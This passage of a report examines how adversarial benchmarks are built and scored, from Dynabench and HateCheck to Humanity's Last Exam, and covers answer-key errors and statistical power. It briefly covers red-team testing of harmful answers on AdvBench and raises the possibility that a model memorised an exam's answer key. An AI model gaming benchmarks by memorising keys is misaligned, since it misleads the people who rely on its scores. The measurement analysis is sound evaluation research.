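The simulation is weaker evidence about large models because its networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters. The first networks correctly classified just 73% of CIFAR-10's training images and 68% of SNLI's training examples. The simulation also only reweighted existing examples, whereas human writers can add new ones.

### How the theory fits the 20-round study

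The theory guarantees most of its improvement within three rounds, but in the study by Wallace and colleagues the adversarial data fell behind at first and took the lead only after round four. These results don't conflict, because they describe different things.

| | Theory | 20-round study |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in a round | All of the model's errors | Errors among 550 new statements |
| Data in the mix | Original questions and errors only | All checked statements, including those the model got right |
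| What is tested | Majority vote of all the models | The latest model alone |
| Test questions | All questions of interest | 979 expert statements about ten passages |
| Comparison | One model with error $e$ | Models trained on ordinary data |
| Type of result | Worst case | One experiment |

The number of errors writers find in each round probably matters most. In the theory, writers find every error each model makes, so three rounds provide an enormous amount of information. A real round of 550 statements finds only some of the errors, and the next round can improve the model just by finding more of them. Twenty real rounds may therefore provide less information than three theoretical ones.

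The study's models were also too inaccurate for the theory to guarantee any improvement. Even the best RoBERTa got 15.6% of the expert statements wrong. If $e$ were that high, $11e^2$ would be about 27%, which is higher than $e$ itself.

Both sources describe slowing progress. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because their validation scores were beginning to level off. But the theorem can't explain why RoBERTa still made so many errors, because at $e = 0.156$ the error that may be unavoidable under it is about 0.3%. RoBERTa's remaining errors more likely came from the model's limits or from too little data. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theorem. The theorem matters more for accurate models that go through many thorough rounds.

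### Keeping old tests

Forgetting would be a practical problem for any platform that keeps replacing its target model. Kiela and colleagues warned of "cyclical" progress, in which writers concentrate on the current model's weaknesses, and the next model lacks these weaknesses but loses abilities that earlier rounds had tested. They proposed testing each new model on the questions from all earlier rounds and on any good fixed test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compared this to software testing, where programmers keep old tests when they write new ones.

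They also argued that writers will eventually fix any bias by continuing to exploit it, as long as earlier rounds still count. The theory gives a reason to doubt this. It assumes that writers find every error in every round and that the mix includes all earlier rounds, yet models can still forget because each round counts for less over time.

Projects that ran only a few real rounds show no forgetting. In Dynabench's hate-speech task, Kiela and colleagues report that the later models had the highest accuracy on all four rounds. The final target model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. RoBERTa's score on the first round of Adversarial NLI rose by about 5 points as Nie and colleagues added data from later rounds. But both projects kept the old data in training and stopped after three or four rounds, when each round could still make up a large share of the training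 data. In the theory, forgetting becomes a danger much later. The 20-round study is closer to that point, but its published validation results pool the held-out statements, which could hide a decline on any one round.

An average over all earlier rounds has the same weakness. If a model forgets everything from one of 20 equally weighted rounds, its average falls by only 5 points, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide that. Giving recent rounds more weight makes this worse. If each round counts 10% less than the one after it, the oldest of 20 rounds makes up only 1.5% of the score. It would be safer to publish a separate score for each round and investigate any large drop.

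Even separate scores cover only abilities that some target model lacked, as Bowman and Dahl pointed out. Ordinary fixed tests can cover the other abilities, and at least some of these tests should come from different sources than the training data. In the randomised study, training RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled BERT lowered its score by less than a point on questions from familiar sources and by more than 4 points on questions from other sources.

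## Which failures each method finds and what its score means

A short calculation shows how easily a random sample of questions can miss a rare failure. If a failure affects a share $q$ of all questions, the chance that at least one of $n$ random questions triggers it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a failure affects 1 question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 questions, or roughly $3/q$ for a failure that affects a fraction $q$ of questions. That test would contain three cases on average, and someone would still have to notice them among the roughly 3,000 other errors that a 90% accurate model would make.

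A person who suspects that a model has a particular failure can write a question to trigger it and see the result at once. A wrong answer shows that the failure exists but not how common it is, because the writer would see the same answer whether the failure affects 1 question in 10 or 1 in 10,000. If none of the questions trigger the failure, the result is even harder to interpret, because the writer may not have thought of the right question.

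A random test with no failures puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate. If a model gets through 1,000 random questions without failing, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Comparing two models takes more questions, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows for tests of whether models give harmful answers. If one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, a test using AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. A model that gave no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts would have a rate below about 0.6% on prompts of that kind, but that bound would not cover an attacker who words requests differently.

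### Paying people to find confident errors

In Beat the Machine, Attenberg and colleagues looked for errors that a classifier made with high confidence, which they called "unknown unknowns". A firm can find borderline cases by checking the pages its classifier labels with low confidence, but nothing marks the pages it labels wrongly with high confidence. The researchers had people search for such pages to test two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

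Attenberg and colleagues tried several designs. At first, players earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, but they had to wait minutes or hours for human judges to decide whether it was wrong. The next design immediately showed players how the classifier had labeled each page. Players then submitted harmless pages that it called hateful, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong. The final design had a separate task for each kind of error and paid the full 50 cents only for errors the classifier made with nearly 100% confidence.

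Attenberg and colleagues compared the players' results with those of the usual check, in which people inspect a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the usual check | Errors among pages from players |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with complete confidence. The usual check mostly found borderline cases.

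None of these percentages is the classifier's error rate. The usual check includes extra pages the classifier is unsure about, so it finds more errors than a plain random sample would. The players saw the verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so their 27% leaves out pages they tried and dropped. The comparison therefore doesn't show that players needed less time per error.

There is better evidence that the two methods find different failures. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of the players' pages, and it labeled the others well, so the errors followed patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the usual check, and a classifier trained on those errors did poorly on the players' pages. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later proposed giving workers a starting point. A program learns simple rules that approximate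 how the model makes its confident predictions, and workers look for cases that contradict a rule.

### A checklist of known weaknesses

Researchers can also list the weaknesses they know about and write test cases for each. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for hate-speech classifiers in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

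Röttger and colleagues chose 29 abilities from a list of 59 and wrote 3,728 test cases for them. The cases for 18 of the abilities are hateful posts, including some with deliberate misspellings. The cases for the other 11 are harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as a statement that nobody in a certain group deserves to die. They left out humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful.

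All four models that Röttger and colleagues tested had serious weaknesses. Google's Perspective did best, with 76.6% correct overall, but it got only 3.8% of the harmless negated statements right and 15.6% of the posts that quoted hate to denounce it. Two versions of BERT had nearly equal F1 scores on ordinary test data from their own sources (70.8 and 70.3), but their weaknesses differed. One was right on 34.9% of the cases that mentioned women and 71.0% of those that mentioned disabled people. The other was right on 52.3% of the cases that mentioned women and 37.1% of those that mentioned disabled people.

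The overall HateCheck score, like a verified error rate, does not estimate how often a model fails in use. Röttger and colleagues chose how many cases to write for each weakness, and 69% of the cases are hateful, compared with 5% to 6% of the posts in the data used to train the BERT models. A program that called everything hateful would score 69% on HateCheck, higher than both BERT models. The scores on individual tests are more useful, but Röttger and colleagues caution that a good score shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

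A checklist also needs adapting for each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages but dropped the ones for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

### Four rounds of hate-speech attacks

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues describe the adversarial data that became Dynabench's hate-speech task. They trained 20 people and paid them £16 an hour to write posts that a RoBERTa classifier would misclassify. After each of the first three rounds, they retrained the classifier on the new posts. The last two columns of the table give each target model's F1 score, averaged over the two labels, on test sets from the later rounds.

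| Round | Target's error rate | Subtle abuse as a share of hateful posts | Target's F1 on round 3 test | Target's F1 on round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | Not recorded | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 15% | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 24% | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 29% | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The error rate is a poor guide to how much the model improved between rounds. It fell by 20 points from the first round to the second, although the second target model did no better than the first on either of the later test sets. Part of the reason for the drop is that half of the posts in the second round were minimal edits of other posts, which people made without seeing the model's answers. The first round had no such edits.

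From the second round to the third, the error rate fell by only 6.5 points, but the target's score rose by about 14 points on both tests. By then the writers had more practice and were taking ideas from real hateful posts. They also wrote more subtle abuse, which fooled the models 46.4% of the time over the whole project, compared with 18.2% for threats. The labels also became more debatable, with agreement between checkers falling from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

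Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck as a measure that stayed the same from round to round. Accuracy on it rose from 60% for the first target to about 95% for the last. But the second target did worse than the first on HateCheck's harmless posts, getting only 67% right, a decline that the error rate had not shown.

However, HateCheck was not fully independent of the training data. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave the writers a list of 22 kinds of difficult post, taken from earlier research. Many of HateCheck's tests came from similar research, and some of the same people worked on both projects. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 posts that matched HateCheck cases apart from capital letters and punctuation. These are far too few to explain the improvement, but the writers had deliberately covered many of the same weaknesses using different wording. The 95% is good evidence that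 training removed those weaknesses, but little evidence about any others.

In principle, adversarial writers can find weaknesses that nobody has listed. The project by Vidgen and colleagues is weak support for this, since they state that earlier research had already established every weakness they report. However, they were collecting training data, not trying to catalogue new kinds of failure. Röttger and colleagues recommend adversarial collection for the narrower purpose of keeping up with changes in language that a fixed checklist misses.

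### Making two models' error rates comparable

A verified error rate reflects the writers as well as the model. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than the crowdworkers behind Adversarial NLI did. If they are right, changing the writers could raise the rate even if the model stayed the same. Pay also matters, since Beat the Machine found that a flat bonus attracted the easiest errors. Some of the hate-speech writers raised their success rate by reusing one sentence pattern and changing only the group it named, until Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice.

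The limit on tries can greatly change the error rate per try even if the writers' skill stays the same. Suppose that a writer has a 50% chance of fooling the model with each try on half the passages and no chance on the other half, and stops after a success or on reaching the limit. With a limit of 5 tries, one passage of each kind produces, on average, a total of 0.97 errors in 6.94 tries, a rate of 14.0%. With a limit of 10, the two produce almost 1 error in 12 tries, a rate of 8.3%. The higher limit makes the model look much better, although writers fool it on slightly more of the passages (50% instead of 48%).

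Even for a single dataset, papers can report different error rates. Vidgen and colleagues give an overall error rate of 36.6% for their 41,255 posts, while Kiela and colleagues list 43.90% for a dataset of the same size from the same project. Neither paper explains the difference.

To compare two models fairly, organisers would need the same group of writers to attack both during the same period, with the same passages, pay, instructions and limit on tries. They would assign the models at random, hide which one a writer is facing, and have the same checkers judge all the questions. Kaushik and colleagues used random assignment in their study of training data, so this is practical with hundreds of writers.

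The number of writers matters as well as the number of questions. Suppose writers' success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and a different group of ten writers attacks each of two models. The difference between the two models' rates then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many questions each writer produces. Having every writer attack both models, in random order, removes much of this noise because a skilled writer raises both rates.

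Bowman and Dahl propose periodic adversarial competitions but leave their rules open. Researchers would still rely on a conventional benchmark for frequent testing during development. The rates at which writers fool models would not be comparable from year to year, because the writers would change and learn. Organisers could enter the same old model in every competition as a reference. If writers fool it twice as often as they did the year before, the writers have probably improved. Even a perfectly fair competition would only rank models by how hard they are to fool, and would not show how often ordinary users encounter the errors.

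### Questions that people answer better than models

Checking that a question has a correct answer does not show that people find it easier than models do. To measure this, researchers can borrow item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version with two parameters per question, the probability that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

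$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the test-taker's skill, $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ is its discrimination, which measures how strongly the result depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. When skill is one unit above difficulty, it is 73% if $\gamma_j = 1$ and 95% if $\gamma_j = 3$. If $\gamma_j = 0$, everyone has a 50% chance, so the question doesn't measure skill.

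A plain success rate doesn't show whether success on a question depends on skill. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of Georgia, which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. About as many people might get this right as a hard but clear question, such as who founded Tbilisi. But success on the clear question should rise with skill, while success on the ambiguous one depends on which Georgia the test-taker picks.

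Sung and colleagues use the theory to define AdvScore, a measure of how adversarial a question is. They estimate the probability that a skilled person answers correctly and subtract the same probability for a skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of the people or models tested. The difference is the margin $\mu_j$. The full score is

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1 + \delta_j}(1 + \kappa_j)$$

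The term $\delta_j$ lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous by measuring how much experts' estimated chances of success vary. The term $\kappa_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and rewards questions that distinguish well between skill levels. Neither term can change the score's sign, so a question counts as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely than skilled models to get it right. A published question can therefore stop being adversarial when better models arrive.

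Sung and colleagues also organised two competitions to create AdvQA, a set of trivia questions. In the first, held in spring 2023, experienced trivia writers wrote 399 questions using an interface that showed them several small models' answers and the words that had influenced those answers. An expert editor then revised and filtered the questions. In the second, eight teams of trivia experts played against models and flagged bad questions, which left 182. One asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS, the group of emerging economies. People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia", apparently stopping after the first step.

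Sung and colleagues compared AdvQA with three older adversarial sets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. The first, TrickMe, contains the Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can*. FM2 has claims that people wrote to be hard to fact-check, and Bamboogle has questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state.

| Dataset | Margin between people and models | AdvScore |
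|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

People outperform models by 17 points on AdvQA, and a bonus for distinguishing between skill levels nearly doubles that margin to give an AdvScore of 0.31. TrickMe was the most adversarial set against the 2020 model, but its score then dropped sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so by this measure they are no longer adversarial.

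The ranking depends partly on which people answered the questions. Trivia experts supplied many of the human answers for AdvQA, whereas Bamboogle's came from crowdworkers, one of whom answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Trivia experts would probably have done better, and Bamboogle's score might then have been positive. The early scores are also uncertain because each of the first three years added only one model. AdvQA's writers saw answers only from models much weaker than GPT-4, so its high score suggests that their questions exploited more than those models' quirks. But the measurements end in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

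### How many questions it takes to separate two models

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. Let $d$ be the share of such questions and $\delta$ the true difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

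questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) works through the case of a model with 65% accuracy and another with 60%, whose results have a correlation of 0.30. They disagree in this sense on about 33% of questions, so the test needs 1,028. A common shortcut, which adjusts for the correlation but uses the variance of only one model, gives half that number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends making such a calculation before commissioning a test.

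Many published tests are too small to compare models reliably. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that for several tasks in GLUE, most comparisons of a new model with the best existing one had too little chance of detecting a real difference.

The number of questions needed to compare two models grows quickly as their scores approach 100%. If two models score 80% and 81% and disagree on 5% of questions, the formula gives about 3,900 questions. If they score 98% and 98.1% and disagree on 2%, it gives about 157,000. Bowman and Dahl estimated that the second comparison needs about 100 times as many questions as the first. The increase in this example is only 40-fold because models that are nearly always right can disagree on only a small share of questions.

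When two models are equally accurate, it takes fewer questions to confirm this if they disagree less often. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a harder test can be smaller, but that depends on the disagreement rate rather than on difficulty itself. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the number of questions needed to show that a compressed model, a version that uses less memory, is within 2 points of the original. MMLU needs 2,164 questions, while GPQA, a harder science test, needs only 749 because the two versions disagree on 4.8% of its questions, compared with 14.0% of MMLU's.

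Item response theory also implies that a question gives the most information about a model's skill when the model's chance of answering correctly, $p_{ij}$, is 50%. The information is $\gamma_j^2 p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$, so at a 98% chance the same question gives about a thirteenth as much. A test can therefore be precise for average models and imprecise for the best ones. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found this pattern in 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by subject experts. The questions separated models well in the middle of the range but much less well near the top. Engineering questions were the most informative about strong models but made up only 4% of the test.

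Adversarial questions can help here because they leave out the many questions that every model gets right. The comparison of models at 98% and 98.1% relies on about 3,100 disagreements among 157,000 questions. If all of those disagreements fell within a known 4% of the questions, a test of only those 6,300 or so questions would provide the same evidence about which model is better. But nobody knows in advance which questions the models will disagree on, and choosing questions by one model's errors biases the ranking. A score on the smaller test would also not measure a model's accuracy on the full set.

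### What the questions cost

In figures that Kiela and colleagues collected, an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. In Adversarial NLI, 9.52% of the statements produced verified model errors, so each verified error cost about $10 if the $1.00 average covers every statement collected.

Paying a person to write questions may still be a cheaper way to find a rare failure than random sampling. At $0.50 a question, the 30,000 random questions needed for a 95% chance of including a 1-in-10,000 failure would cost $15,000. A writer who suspects the failure might confirm it for a few dollars. But finding out whether the failure affects 1 question in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 requires a large random sample.

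Reliable labels raise the price of ordinary questions too. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million even with fast workers paid $15 an hour. At about $2 an example, a test able to distinguish 98% accuracy from 98.1% would cost more than $300,000.

Kiela and colleagues argued in 2021 that adversarial datasets might be worth their higher price if they lasted longer as benchmarks. Sung and colleagues' results give little support to this. By 2022, models already outperformed the people tested on both FM2 (from 2021) and Bamboogle (from 2022).

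## Expert questions written against frontier models

In 2019, Mechanical Turk workers needed an average of 3.4 tries and a little over three minutes to produce a verified error from BERT. By late 2024, even people with doctorates often failed to fool the best models. In *Humanity's last exam*, a mathematician who blogs as cesaregardito describes trying to write questions that models would fail for a new test of the same name. The submission site sent each question to three basic models and, if all three failed, to two advanced ones. Questions for good undergraduates did not fool the models. The basic models failed most of the hard master's-level questions, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved them at the first attempt. No question on Galois theory, a standard part of algebra, got through. The mathematician finally had some success with little-known theorems from their own doctoral field.

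The mathematician thought the doctoral topics were less common than the master's-level ones but not necessarily harder, and that the models did much better on hard topics that many people write about. This is one person's recollection, with no record of the failed attempts. Still, it suggests that beating a frontier model required knowledge that was rare in its training data, whereas people writing questions for Adversarial NLI could exploit a model's handling of a single word, such as "believed". Humanity's Last Exam relied on academic experts for such knowledge, and OpenAI's SimpleQA relied on obscure facts.

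### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, wanted a replacement for tests such as MMLU, on which leading models scored above 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they collected the questions. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered co-authorship for any accepted question, $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes totalled $500,000, or $200 for every question in the public set, compared with about $1 per example for Adversarial NLI.

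Writers submitted each question under their own names, with a short answer and a full solution. About three-quarters of the questions ask for an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options. The rules excluded open-ended questions and anything a quick web search would answer, but writers could draw on their own unpublished research.

The site then tried each question on several models. The original preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of o1. An exact-answer question went forward only if all the models got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, where a model can be right by luck, the models together had to do worse than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to revise the question, for instance by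 changing the number of options.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the site | Over 70,000 |
| Questions that beat the models | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 |
| Public test set | 2,500 |

About 19% of attempts produced a question that the models answered incorrectly. Several models all had to get a question wrong, and writers could revise an unsuccessful question and try again, so this figure isn't any one model's error rate.

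Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set and held some back as a private test. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later offered rewards for reports of errors and had students audit the questions.

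At launch in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers acknowledge that these scores were low partly by design, because the questions had been screened against these models. The scores are above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on another run, as the retrained models did in "Beat the AI". DeepSeek R1 is a better test of the exam's difficulty because it came out after the writers had finished. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1 on the whole exam, so the questions were also hard for a strong model the writers had not targeted.

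### SimpleQA and obscure facts

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, paid annotators to write them. Each writer saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. All four were versions of GPT-4 until late in the project, when Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the test would also be useful for evaluating smaller models.

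This is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and the models' errors are independent. The chance that at least one of four models fails is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. The chance that five models all fail is $0.2^5$, or 0.03%.

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's answers more thoroughly. A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first one's answer, and they kept the question only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's. The other 28 exposed real faults, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. They therefore estimate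 that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Wei and colleagues took Claude's low score as a sign that the questions were hard for models in general, not only for OpenAI's. The evidence is mixed, because Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. On the questions it attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. Claude presumably skipped the questions it was least sure of, so neither comparison shows how much the scores depended on which models the questions were written against.

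### Why selecting failures collects wrong answer keys

When a question has the wrong answer key, a model that answers correctly appears to fail. A filter that keeps only questions models get wrong will therefore keep almost all such questions, while rejecting most sound ones. In three cases the mathematician described, a model found a better answer than the intended one, which a less careful question writer would have recorded as a model failure.

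If 5% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answer keys, that would be 3,500 questions. Models would have been marked wrong on nearly all of them, so these questions would have made up about 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. The 5% is hypothetical, but it shows how a modest error rate among submissions can become a large one among the questions that models fail.

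The problem grows as models improve. On a test with two possible answers, let $\delta$ be the share of questions with randomly chosen labels and $e$ the model's error rate on the rest. The model disagrees with half of the random labels, so the share of its apparent failures that come from bad labels is

$$\frac{\delta/2}{\delta/2 + (1-\delta)e}$$

With 2% of the labels random, the result depends heavily on the model:

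| Model's error rate on sound questions | Apparent failures due to bad labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The same 2% of bad labels causes a small share of the measured errors when a model is 90% accurate, but nearly all of them when it is 99.9% accurate. The problem is worse for questions with short written answers, because a random key will hardly ever match the model's answer by chance. Replacing $\delta/2$ with $\delta$ raises the middle figure from 51% to 67%. In filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues, stronger adversaries left more questions on which people disagreed, which fits this pattern.

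The theory of repeated rounds has a matching result. Shirali and colleagues' three-round guarantee assumes that every label is correct. In a separate theorem, they let a share $\delta$ of the questions have random labels and assume that model builders come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable error. If $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the randomly labelled questions make up at least a fixed fraction of the training mix for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\epsilon$.

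One round shows why. If $\delta = 2\%$ of questions are randomly labelled, every model gets half of those wrong, which is 1% of all questions. If $\epsilon = 1\%$, the first model can get at most another 1% wrong among the sound questions, so bad labels cause at least half of its errors. The second model trains on equal parts original questions and questions the first model got wrong, so randomly labelled questions make up at least $(2\% + 50\%)/2 = 26\%$ of its training mix. Models that train on such a mix can become worse at the sound questions.

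The theorem assumes that writers find every model error and that nobody checks the labels. Real projects do check them, and the theorem shows how important this is. In the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had a harder job because they had to judge graduate-level solutions in a few minutes.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

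FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, used human reviewers and AI tools to check the exam's biology and chemistry answers against published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, replied with their own estimates of how often experts disagree with the answer key: 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from the definition of an error. Disagreement also doesn't prove the key wrong, since the dissenting expert may be mistaken. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version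 of the exam that they would keep updating.

The most extensive correction, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from the Chinese company Alibaba and covered all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its solution, several models attempted it eight times, and the company's own experts decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second, two independent teams proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, and the company's experts chose the final versions of 1,143. They could not establish whether the other 689 were valid, and released them as a separate "uncertain" set.

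One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes the next words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question was what the probability of acceptance is if the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because calculations on different chips differ very slightly. But the acceptance probability is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, capped at 1. For identical models that ratio is exactly 1, so a model that gave this textbook answer was marked wrong.

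Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore report separate results for the questions whose wording or answer they edited. All scores below are for text-only questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
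| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Correcting the errors raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points and left the order of the models the same, apart from breaking a tie.

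Dividing a model's gain on all questions in the table by its gain on the edited ones gives an estimate of the share that were edited. The result is about 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change to their wording or answer. That is well above the organisers' 15.4%, though some of the edits only repaired notation or formatting.

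The edited questions were easier than the unedited ones. Grok scored 43.1% on the edited questions after correction, but its overall scores imply only about 24% on the rest. DeepSeek's figures show a similar gap. One would expect this if the models of 2024 had failed many of the faulty questions because the answer keys were wrong rather than because the questions were hard.

Another possible explanation is that the corrected answers moved towards what models tend to say, because models helped to check the questions and suggest repairs. The company's experts made the final decisions, and its own Qwen model gained no more than competing models did, but neither fact rules this out.

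Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. Models must state their confidence in each answer, so a model that is confident in a correct answer gets a worse calibration score when the key is wrong. On the edited questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

SimpleQA also has a corrected version, although the original's estimated error rate was only 3%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong labels and balancing the topics. The work came from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on the new set, 55.6. The F-score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with its accuracy on those it attempts. The best F-score on the original set at launch was 44.8, for o1-preview, but the two sets differ too much for the gap to be a reliable measure of progress.

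### How quickly the questions age

The first round of Adversarial NLI was written against BERT, which scored 0% on it, but RoBERTa had already reached 73.8% by the time Nie and colleagues published it. The third round was harder, with a best score of 48.3%.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose about fivefold in just over a year. The best scores at launch, in January 2025, were around 8%. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had 40.4% on the original text-only questions and 48.2% on the corrected ones. Newer models have probably done better. The exam lasted until Christmas 2025, which the mathematician had offered to bet against, but with scores rising this quickly it is unlikely to stay useful for many years.

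Scores on difficult tests rise quickly even without adversarial selection. FrontierMath consists of research-level problems that take experts hours or days. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 40.7% of its first three tiers by December 2025. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. Selecting questions that current models miss keeps initial scores near zero, but apparently does little to slow later gains.

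Wrong answer keys limit how high a model can score without having memorised them. If about 26% of the text-only questions in the original exam were faulty, and a perfect model matched the original key on a fifth of those, as the best current models did, it would score about 79%. This estimate is rough, because a perfect model might give the intended answer to a badly worded question, and some of the "uncertain" questions may be faulty too. But a score far above 80% on the uncorrected exam would suggest that a model had memorised the key, much as GPT-5.2 seemed to have learned unstated requirements in SWE-bench Verified.

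The private questions were meant to detect this, but Scale AI's leaderboard page doesn't include scores on them, so outsiders can't compare a model's public and private results. The organisers list models released after the exam separately, because their developers could have seen the questions.

### Questions written by models

If experts can barely write questions that are hard enough, models might write them instead. Several systems use models this way, and they differ mainly in how they establish the right answer.

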